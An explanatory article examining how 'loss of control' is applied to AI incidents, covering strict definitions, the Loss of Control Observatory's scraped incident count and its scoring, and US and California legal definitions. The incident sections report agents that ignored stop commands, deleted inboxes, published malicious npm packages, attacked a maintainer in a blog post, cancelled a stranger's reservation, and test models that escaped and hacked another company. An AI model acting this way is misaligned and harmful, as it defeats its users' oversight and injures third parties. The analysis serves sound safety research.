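# The Costs of Overusing "Loss of Control" as an AI Warning: Alarm Fatigue, Credibility and Concept Creep

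## What "loss of control" means and what it is to stretch it

"Loss of control" is a term from AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. It originally meant a situation in which an AI system keeps acting and nobody can direct or stop it. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this possibility long before anyone could build such a system. Since 2023 the term has spread from research papers to government briefings, company safety policies and legislation, and has picked up a second, much looser use. Incident trackers now also apply it to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that delete files and to chatbots that disregard an instruction. For example, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in the incident monitor of the OECD,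 an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the term to more than 300 events from July 2026, including cases in which systems lied or ignored instructions.

Critics expect the looser use to make the warning less effective. Defenders answer that people learn about large failures from small ones, and that both belong under the same name.

### The strict definition

The usual reference point is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its first edition, in January 2025, described AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last condition to say that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The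 new wording includes a runaway system that engineers could still recapture at enormous expense, a case the 2025 wording left unclear.

The word "anyone's" excludes a model that criminals steal and use, because somebody still directs it even though its owner has lost control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect runaway systems, draws the same boundary and treats the AI as a tool when a human deliberately directs the harm.

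Bengio and colleagues set the bar this high because loss of control is a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Some experts call such scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is a real possibility. Governments may have to prepare well in advance, since a first case might leave no chance to recover. The report therefore treats loss of control separately from the unintended behaviour of present systems, which it discusses under reliability. The catastrophic scenarios would all require a system with capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

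This covers only what the report calls active loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 also describes a passive route, in which people stop supervising systems whose decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow.

A narrow definition is practical for anyone who has to plan a response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the strict definition because catastrophic cases "merit different treatment and urgency", while conceding that there is no general agreement on the term. The plan's most extreme measures have governments shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. Such measures would be out of proportion to an incident like a deleted folder.

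### Reduced oversight and operator displeasure

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does and to correct, limit or stop it. An operator can be furious with a system and still have full oversight of it, but much of the looser use of "loss of control" confuses that anger with a loss of oversight. Three invented cases help show the difference.

A tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter accusing her landlord of a theft that never happened, and the model declines. She is annoyed, but she can rephrase the request, try another product or write the letter herself, and the developer can retrain the model if it thinks the refusal was a mistake. The refusal causes operator displeasure but does not reduce anyone's oversight.

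An engineer sets an agent to clear out old log files, sees it start on the wrong directory and types "stop". The agent carries on. She types it again, and after four minutes she kills the process from another window. Oversight was temporarily reduced, because the ordinary way of correcting the agent failed and some files were deleted in the meantime. But she regained control quickly and with little effort, so the event falls well short of loss of control in the strict sense.

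In the last case, an agent has copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, pays for them from untraceable accounts, and starts a new copy whenever a host shuts one down. Neither its developer nor the police nor the cloud companies can stop it. This is loss of control in the strict sense. It would be even if the agent only translated poetry and everyone was happy with the results, because the definition depends on whether people can intervene, not on whether they currently want to.

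The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sets the threshold at the same point. Its *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model diverging so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. By this test, the tenant's refusal does not come close to loss of control, and the engineer's case no longer qualifies once killing the process works.

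Label inflation means applying a term for severe events to milder or different ones. Calling the ignored "stop" a loss of control stretches the term to a milder event of a related kind. It is much harder to defend using the term for the refusal, which is an entirely different kind of event.

There is a respectable case for the milder stretch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular. The engineer lost control of a directory for four minutes, though her company may have lost nothing it cared about. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, so defined, has existed for a long time. The view is coherent, but it makes "loss of control" a poor warning on its own, because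 a listener also needs to know who lost control and of what.

### The complaint, and how much stands behind it

In November 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a comparison of definitions of loss of control from research and policy, which found no consensus (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The researchers warn that this could lead to "crying wolf" over events that fall short, and could feed scepticism about loss of control as a "remote, impalpable, and speculative threat". One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They class this as a "Deviation" rather than a loss of control, because regaining control was simple. By contrast, of the 12 scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost, the least costly came to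 about $30 billion.

Critics of the wider use of "loss of control" say it may cause three harms. People who receive many warnings that need no action may respond more weakly to the next one. The people who issue the warnings may lose credibility with the public. And money, staff and legislation may go to the wrong problem because two problems share a name.

The evidence for blurred priorities is the most direct, since some of it comes from people who work on the subject. A policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that loss of control is "poorly defined to date" and covers a "very wide spectrum". They add that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown both technically qualify, although the two call for different detection and governance. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the British government's AI Security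 Institute, calls the notion slippery and hard to communicate about. Bollinger and colleagues' own study has the same problem. It credits the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents, but also says that nobody has validated its detection frameworks against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". Those statements are consistent only if the term means something wider in the Observatory's name than in the study's threat models.

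Some critics who complain about blurred priorities don't want to return to the strict sense of "loss of control". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the terms people use for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy, and this criticism covers talk of superintelligent entities escaping human oversight. Using the term more strictly would not resolve that objection, because it applies to the strict sense too.

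Some people do dismiss warnings about loss of control, but it is unclear why. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) mocks the industry's warnings: "Loss of control is a constant fear, say the people in control." But Jones is attacking predictions of human extinction and a long run of failed technology forecasts, and doesn't discuss deleted files or ignored instructions. The piece shows that some of the audience already thinks the industry is crying wolf. It is no evidence that loose use of the term is the reason, and someone who had always used it strictly would have met the same scorn. Officials have noticed the danger to credibility. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the risk of AI systems evading human control in October 2025 and then, according to the House of Lords Library, promised to choose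 his words carefully "given the risk of hype and scaremongering".

For weaker response Stix and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism and no measurements. Their wording is that unclear definitions "could" have this effect.

### The precursor reply

The main answer to all this is that minor events are precursors, produced by the same mechanisms that could produce serious ones. A field that ignores them has to learn from disasters instead. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest of the agent incidents that developers disclosed between May and September 2026 as an early warning. The panel called for incident reporting like that already used in aviation and medicine.

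AI researchers have a further reason to study small events. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can fully observe loss of control only once they can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down. Anyone who wants advance warning therefore has to study less serious events. Laboratory tests supply some of these, but in *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) object that tests for scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers or users do not share) may elicit behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. They therefore argue for collecting real-world incidents. Even Stix and colleagues allow that some contained events may be "canaries in the coal mine".

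This reply depends on the mechanism, which is often unknown. The engineer's agent may have ignored "stop" because the software passed on new messages only after each batch of deletions had finished, a bug that a programmer can fix in an afternoon. Or training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that the agent read the instruction and carried on regardless. A more capable agent with the same disposition might also find ways to keep its process running. The two cases look identical to the engineer, but only the second is much of a precursor to the runaway system on its rented servers. *A Behavioural Framework* acknowledges that existing studies don't establish which combination of behaviours would mark a system as approaching loss of control and which are isolated failures in a particular test.

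The precursor argument is a strong reason to record the ignored "stop" and find out why it happened, but it doesn't show that the record should use the same name as the catastrophe. Bollinger and colleagues supply the further argument that defenders of the shared name need. They argue that loss of control may happen by degrees, as operators who find an agent useful check its work less and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. If there is no single moment at which control is lost, people who wait for one before using the term will always use it too late.

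### A label as a signal

Whoever hears that a "loss of control incident" has happened will adjust their level of worry before knowing any details. How far they should adjust depends on the label's predictive value, the share of labelled events that turn out to be the serious thing:

predictive value = serious events under the label ÷ all events under the label

Suppose 100 events in a year are labeled "loss of control" and 10 of them are serious. The label's predictive value is 10%, so someone who hears only the label should assume a 10% chance that the event is serious. If trackers extend the label to refusals, ignored instructions and small deletions, so that 1,000 events carry it and the same 10 are serious, the predictive value falls to 1%.

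"Serious" has to mean something milder here than loss of control in the strict sense, such as an event in which people had real trouble stopping a system that was doing grave damage. There are no confirmed cases in the strict sense, so by that standard every label would have a predictive value of zero.

The example also assumes that none of the 900 added events are serious, which favors the narrow label. Trackers who wait for obvious disasters will overlook some serious events that looked trivial at first. Suppose 20 serious events took place, and the narrow label caught 10 of them while the wide label caught 18. The wide label's predictive value is then 1.8%, still far below the narrow label's 10%, but it misses only a tenth of the serious events, while the narrow label misses half.

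Which label is better depends on how people respond to it. If every labelled event gets a $1,000 investigation, the wide label costs an extra $900,000 and finds eight more serious events, at $112,500 each. That is worth paying if missing one costs tens of millions. If the response is one of the network shutdowns in Gruetzemacher's plan, the narrow label would cause nine needless shutdowns for every useful one and the wide label about 55, which no government would put up with for long.

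These calculations all assume that the investigator treats the thousandth event with the same care as the tenth. An ideal investigator would discount each alert by the right amount and still act whenever the stakes justified it. Real people may discount far too much, or not at all, or skip the label and read the description underneath. Arithmetic can't settle whether they respond less, but an experiment could. Researchers would show two groups of on-call engineers the same stream of events, one group under a narrow label and the other under a wide one, and time how long each takes to act on the event that matters.

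## The Loss of Control Observatory's count of incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory searches social media for cases in which AI systems acted against the wishes of the people using them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs it with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its method comes from *Scheming in the wild*, in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The paper's introduction uses "loss of control" in the strict sense, and none of the incidents the paper describes meets that definition. The Observatory is therefore useful for examining which incidents a wider use of the term includes and how carefully they are selected.

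### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts from X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned an AI product, contained a word that suggested scheming or expressed shock or fear, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They required the image or link because it might contain a transcript, which is better evidence than a user's description. Users can fake screenshots but can't doctor shared chat links, though screenshots can also show agents working outside a chat window.

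A cheap language model then screened the posts. It was instructed to rate borderline posts upwards, because missing a relevant case at this stage would be worse than keeping an irrelevant one. It removed 94.6% of the posts, leaving 183,420.

Next, a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, about one in 205.

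The last step was to merge posts about the same event. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand and arrived at 698 incidents. Merging had a large effect on famous cases. For example, 112 posts about a single deleted inbox became one incident.

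Even after checking by hand, the researchers counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, though the posts appear to cover only two events. By the researchers' own descriptions, one post is a round-up of several agents' mishaps, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and one is a follow-up to a codebase wipe already on the list. A few errors of this size would not change the overall result, and the researchers say the true number of unique incidents could be slightly higher or lower than theirs.

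### What a score of 5 means

The scores mostly reflect how strong and credible Claude judged the evidence to be that scheming, or something related to it, had happened. Severity also affects the upper scores, so a single number mixes confidence that the incident happened with how serious it was.

| Score | What the rubric requires | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with an ordinary error less plausible; but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
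| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, with either significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

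Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, which the rubric allows for behaviour that is "relatively minor in scope" or for something more alarming with a weak source. Only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or higher. If 7 is the threshold for a serious event, the label's predictive value is about 4%. Even that overstates it, because a well-documented deception can score 7 without doing much damage.

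Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude that scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should be a reliable indicator of trends, but the trend they published includes scores of 5 and 6. They also had Claude rate harm on a separate scale, whose top grade is a global, irrecoverable catastrophe, but they didn't use that rating to decide what counts as an incident.

The rubric is stricter about excluding mere operator displeasure than critics of the wider label might expect. A chatbot that declines a harmful request scores 0 unless there is evidence that the refusal was strategic, so the tenant who wanted a false accusation written would not appear in the data. The instructions also exclude jokes, complaints about political bias and cases where the user tricked the system into misbehaving. Under these instructions, Claude must assume an ordinary error when in doubt and ignore how alarmed the user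 sounds.

"Misalignment" in the instructions is still a broad term, covering anything from a long campaign against the user's wishes to a single action that departs from what the user asked for.

### How well the scoring works

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked 52 posts, only some of which contained examples of the behaviours they were looking for. Two human experts scored each post, and the researchers averaged the two scores, or had the experts discuss them if they differed by more than two points. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each.

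The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. All nine were very consistent across runs, at 0.81 to 0.98.

These figures are respectable, but the comparison makes Claude look slightly better than it is. The average of two people's ratings is less noisy than either person's alone, and the researchers chose Claude because it did best on these same 52 posts.

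The bigger problem is that suitable posts are so rare in the real data. If Claude wrongly put one unsuitable post in a thousand above the threshold, the 183,420 posts would produce about 180 false entries, a fifth of the 895. A test on 52 hand-picked posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low, so it can't show whether 2% or 20% of the entries are false. Researchers would learn much more by taking a random sample of a few hundred entries and contacting the people who posted them.

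Contacting people would also help to check whether the incidents are authentic. Agreement between Claude and the experts shows that they read the rubric the same way, but a convincing fake screenshot would fool both. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and acknowledge that some of the rest may be inauthentic.

### Four incidents

The incidents vary a lot in how far anyone's oversight suffered.

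In one of the mildest incidents, Claude, working in a coding tool, removed adult content from a user's configuration file without mentioning it. The user found out and confronted it. The incident mostly involved operator displeasure, which was justified, along with a small and brief loss of visibility while the user was unaware of the edit. The user could still put the lines back.

The highest-scoring incident, and the only one to score 8, involved matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, submitted a change to the library's code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released its standing instructions, which had not been designed to produce anything like this.

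The agent harmed Shambaugh and acted against its owner's intentions. But the rejection stood, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report that the owner tried and failed to stop the agent. Failing to supervise an agent is a different problem from being unable to stop it.

The inbox case is closer to a failure of control. Another OpenClaw agent, with access to the email of a user named Summer Yue, deleted or archived hundreds of messages while Yue sent it several commands to stop. The incident reduced oversight in the same way as the engineer's case in the previous section, which involved log files instead of emails, but it was limited to one agent and one inbox.

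In the fourth case oversight failed more thoroughly. A coding agent suggested that its user create dummy packages for educational purposes on npm, a public registry from which programmers download code. It obtained the user's credentials and published malicious packages to the live registry. When the user told it to stop, it carried on. The user then couldn't remove the packages, because the agent had caused problems with the account's two-factor authentication. The registry's staff could presumably still take them down, so the event falls short of loss of control in the strict sense.

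The npm case also shows that the rules did not exclude every post they were meant to. Claude was instructed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, and this one had only an email exchange. Shaffer Shane and colleagues flag it as a rare exception that appears authentic.

The npm agent scored no higher than 7, below the matplotlib agent, although people had much more trouble controlling the npm agent. That is reasonable for a scheming rubric, on which incidents score higher for strategy, concealment and good evidence. But the scores are therefore a poor guide to loss of control, even in a broad sense.

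### One set of incidents under three names

The study calls the 698 events "scheming-related incidents" in its text and "misalignment incidents" in the chart that plots them. It recommends the method as a way to monitor loss of control, and the project that continues the count has "loss of control" in its name.

Scheming requires both a misaligned goal and concealment. "Scheming-related" requires only one of the two, so an agent that disobeys openly qualifies. Loss of control in the strict sense requires far more. Each change of name is easy to understand, since the researchers study small events for what they might reveal about large ones. But readers who see only the term "loss of control" will assume something far worse than most of the events it covers.

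Other names were available, such as "AI misalignment", which OpenAI used in its own reporting framework, published in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

Sina's Chinese news item *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures that CLTR released on 28 August 2026. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

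News coverage focused on the near-doubling from June to July, which was due in large part to a low count in June. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, slightly below the March peak. The last month of the original study, from 9 February to 12 March, had 319 incidents, more than July. If the Observatory counted the same way throughout, the rate of reports in the summer was about the same as in late winter, with a dip in between, and the new record was about 8% above the old one.

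The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August, but it is unclear what period this total covers. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) both assign it to 2026. Sina's headline does too, but the article text gives only the end date.

The total is more likely to be cumulative than to cover 2026 alone. The study's data begin in October 2025, but the Observatory opened in February 2026, so it could truthfully say it "recorded" every incident in 2026, including those that happened in 2025. Subtracting the first 698 incidents leaves 966 for the 150 days after 12 March, or 6.4 a day, which is between June's 5.3 and July's 9.9. However, a total for 2026 alone would also fit the monthly figures. If the total is cumulative, the outlets that attributed it to 2026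 included at least 65 incidents from autumn 2025.

Coverage changed the Observatory's wording more than its numbers. The News International wrote of systems "escaping users' control", and the OECD monitor's summary has a similar phrase. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026), a story from the Russian agency TASS, gave more than 330 incidents for July, apparently applying the 30-day figure to the calendar month. It also credited the study to the government institute that funds the Observatory. PhoneArena reported that "UK regulators" had called for governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily, but the call came from the Observatory.

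A second story from the same Pakistani outlet, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), referred to "rogue AI models". It mixed the count with that summer's test-environment breakouts, in which models took unauthorised actions against real systems, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The breakout cases came from AI developers and the AI Security Institute, not from users' posts on X.

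The same story includes an agent that removed a gym member from a waiting list to give its user the place, "without any request". According to a fuller account from Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, an Australian man who was fourth on the list had asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation could not be undone.

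Nobody had told the agent to remove anyone, and it wronged the person who lost the place. The man had asked to move up, though, and never tried to stop the agent. The agent pursued his request by unacceptable means, which is a serious fault in a product that acts on people's behalf, but "slipping their users' control" is a misleading description of that fault.

### The case for counting anyway

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that most of the harm from the incidents they counted was limited, low in severity or easy to reverse, because agents so far work mainly with code and data, which people can often restore from backups.

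They also list exceptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a company's production systems and two and a half years of student submissions. Google's Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a crypto treasury sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. An internal coding tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. The most serious entry is a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot reinforced a user's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide.

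The researchers add that the more severe harms are the hardest to attribute to scheming. An agent that misreads "clear the cache" can erase a drive without concealing anything or pursuing any goal of its own. The precursor argument is therefore weaker for some of the most frightening cases, because a more capable system should make fewer such mistakes.

The Observatory's best argument for counting incidents is how fast the count grew. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose by 1.3. If people had just been complaining more, all three should have risen by similar factors. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

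That is good evidence against one explanation, but others remain. Several companies released more capable coding agents during those months, and OpenClaw itself appeared in November 2025. If five times as many agents were in use in March as in October, incidents would have risen about fivefold even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this. To measure how prone agents are to misbehave, they would need to know how often agents had the opportunity and didn't take it, and only the AI companies have figures like that. The total matters to somebody planning an emergency service whatever the cause, but the rise doesn't show that models are becoming harder to control.

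The researchers compare their project to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors in Britain report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can confirm every report, but together the reports are still informative, especially when those about one drug suddenly increase. The comparison reasonably justifies using unverified posts, but it supports the name "loss of control" less well. "Suspected side effect" covers anything from a rash to liver failure, whereas "loss of control", in the sense used in the study's introduction, covers only the worst case.

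CLTR has also used the term for that worst case. Common Dreams quotes CLTR researchers as saying that the incidents show "precisely the precursor behaviors" that could evolve into high-stakes scheming and then a "loss of control emergency". CLTR could make the same argument by calling the events seen so far "precursor incidents", and readers would not have to work out which meaning of "loss of control" applies.

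The Observatory finds incidents that other monitors miss. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, captured only a small fraction of the 698. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents of all kinds added to the database from May to July 2026, fewer than half the number the Observatory recorded in July alone. Some of this gap comes from the Observatory's low threshold, but journalists also seldom report deleted databases and aren't looking for agents that ignore a stop command. The Observatory probably misses many cases too, since it covers only posts on X and developers often can't share their employers' transcripts.

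### Anecdotes and the language of intention

A different objection is that reports of this sort are weak evidence of scheming, however carefully they are counted. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made the general argument in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), before the Observatory existed. They compared laboratory research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They thought the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals, and did not define success clearly enough. They saw the same faults in research on scheming, including the use of mentalistic words such as "wants" or "pretends", which assume a mind with intentions.

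The count is open to all three complaints. It has no comparison group of similar tasks that went well. It is hard to show that an incident was wrongly included, because "scheming-related" covers whatever "could inform understanding of" scheming. The incident descriptions also use many words about motives. In one, an agent posed as a different model for seven hours before "confessing". In another, an agent recommended a design that kept itself at the centre of a system, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when its user confronted it.

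Such confessions are weak evidence. When an angry user presses a language model for an explanation, it will usually give one, but the explanation may have nothing to do with what caused the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues urge caution about models' written reasoning on similar grounds, and confessions made after the event deserve at least as much caution.

The incidents reported on X came up while people were trying to get work done, and nobody staged them, so they show that some of these behaviours occur outside the laboratory. This gives the researchers a good reply to the complaint that laboratory tests push models into misbehaving. They also present the incidents as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments, and say that transcripts alone can't establish how common a behaviour is or what causes it.

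The objection to mentalistic language also applies less to some incidents than to others. An observer can report that an agent kept deleting emails after its user typed "stop" and make no claim about what the agent wanted. The agent's failure to stop is also the part of the incident that matters most for oversight. If the Observatory published a separate count of failed stop commands and evaded restrictions, it would avoid most of the argument over whether current models can scheme. That count would also fit the name "loss of control", even in the wide sense, better than a total that includes an edited configuration file.

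Such a count couldn't show whether the agent misunderstood the command or overrode it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call distinguishing scheming from malfunction perhaps their most fundamental problem of interpretation. They expect it to become easier as models grow more competent, because a system that reliably understands complicated instructions is less likely to have misunderstood a simple one.

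## Wide and narrow definitions in law and research

If a monitoring project counts an edited configuration file as a loss-of-control incident, at worst its total is misleading, but if a law does so, companies may have to test for such edits, prevent them or report them. American lawmakers have written both very narrow and very wide definitions. On 29 September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes harm. On the same day two US senators introduced a bill whose definition covers almost any disobedience by an AI system.

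An invented example helps to compare the definitions. A web developer asks a coding agent to tidy up an online shop's code and tells it not to change the price file. The agent edits the file anyway and lists the change in its summary. The developer reads the summary and restores the file from a backup before anyone buys anything at the wrong price.

### One edited file, four definitions

The widest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

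- (A) behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming"
- (B) deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- (C) changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- (D) operates beyond the scope they intended
- (E) pursues goals other than the ones they intended
- (F) subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- (G) otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

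The edited price file fits A, B and D, and fitting one would be enough. The system doesn't have to be powerful. A robot vacuum cleaner that crosses a boundary its owner drew on a map would also fit, although the bill's testing programme is only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, is less clear about such an event. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which concerns the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They argue that systems already on the market may meet it, for example when a model cheats to get a high score on a test. On that reading, the edit to the price file counts too, but "reliably" describes a rate. People can reliably direct an agent that follows such instructions 9,999 times in 10,000,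 and a single edit can't show whether this agent does.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that are unintended and "potentially catastrophic". Because the definition includes consequences, an agent that edits a file might meet it if the file sets a chemical plant's safety limits, but not if the same behaviour only causes a wrong price in an online shop.

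California's law is the narrowest of the four. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, contains four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the largest models must report:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or unauthorised access or changes to them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user
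- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The price file incident fits none of these items. Nobody was hurt, and the agent disclosed its edit. The incident still would not have fit if the agent had hidden the edit, because the last item covers only deception of the company that developed the model, and the agent would have deceived a customer.

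| Definition | Purpose | Does the price file count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing of advanced models | Yes, under three items |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers' own risk assessment | Arguably |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Emergency planning | No, but a more important file might |
| SB 53 | Compulsory reports to the state | No |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's broad definition does less harm than it would in a reporting law, because nobody would have to report the price file. The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the tests or for deploying a model without taking part.

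The breadth would still make the test results harder to use. The Department of Energy would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes every loss-of-control scenario. If a model disregards an instruction in one task out of 10,000, the chance of at least one incident over 100,000 tasks is about 99.995%. A model ten times as obedient would reach the same figure after a million tasks. Any widely used model would be almost certain to cause an incident, so the result wouldn't help distinguish a careless model from a dangerous one. Officials could solve this by publishing a separate rate for each item on the list, but the bill doesn't require them to.

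### Does "harmful to humanity" limit the whole list?

If the bill's closing words applied to all seven items, its definition would be one of the narrowest in use. It would exclude the price file, as well as a model that disabled its own off switch and then did nothing harmful.

The bill's layout counts against this reading. The words about harm are inside item G, after the phrase about unpredictable behaviour, and the other six items are complete without them. If the drafters had wanted to require harm for all seven items, they could have put the condition in the opening line. American courts also tend to apply a limiting phrase only to the words next to it. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court decided that a phrase about minors at the end of a list of three offences limited only the third. Courts sometimes apply a closing phrase to a whole list, but mostly when the list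 is short and the phrase reads naturally after every item.

The best argument for the narrower reading is that the word "otherwise" could imply that the first six items are also ways of behaving unpredictably and harmfully. That implication is weak, because an AI system can pursue the wrong goal quite predictably. The bill's purpose also supports the wide reading, since a testing programme would be of little use if it could count a subverted shutdown only after humanity had come to harm.

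A judge might still reject such a broad reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat irritants that a woman had spread on a rival's doorknob as a "chemical weapon", although the statute's definition seemed to cover them. The justices were mainly concerned about federal intrusion into ordinary state crime, but they also relied on what people normally mean by a chemical weapon. A court could use the same reasoning to exclude a vacuum cleaner from "loss of control". But officials running a test programme would have to start work from the list as written, long before any such ruling.

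### What California's harm condition leaves out

A harm condition keeps trivial events out of the reports, but it can produce strange results. If a frontier model controlling a warehouse robot ignored a stop command and broke a worker's finger, its developer would arguably have to report it. (The duty is uncertain because SB 53 never defines "loss of control".) The developer would not have to report an agent that ignored a stop command and destroyed $900 million worth of data, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. The law's whistleblower provisions have a slightly wider list, in which property damage is enough if somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, but a loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury.

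In late July 2026, within a year of SB 53's passage, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The public found out because OpenAI disclosed it.

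This is the strongest evidence against a definition as narrow as California's, because a government that wants early warning of dangerous AI would surely want to know about a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company. It is much weaker evidence for a definition as wide as Hawley and Blumenthal's, since a law could cover the hack without covering the price file.

OpenAI proposed one way to do that. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means the duty doesn't depend on actual harm, but it is limited to this kind of conduct. The proposal closely fits OpenAI's own recent incident, and it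 would not cover an agent that destroyed a customer's data without breaking in anywhere.

California had other ways to respond besides the reporting duty. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and the state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But officials can only send a subpoena about an incident they know of, and nothing in SB 53 would have brought this one to their attention if OpenAI had kept quiet.

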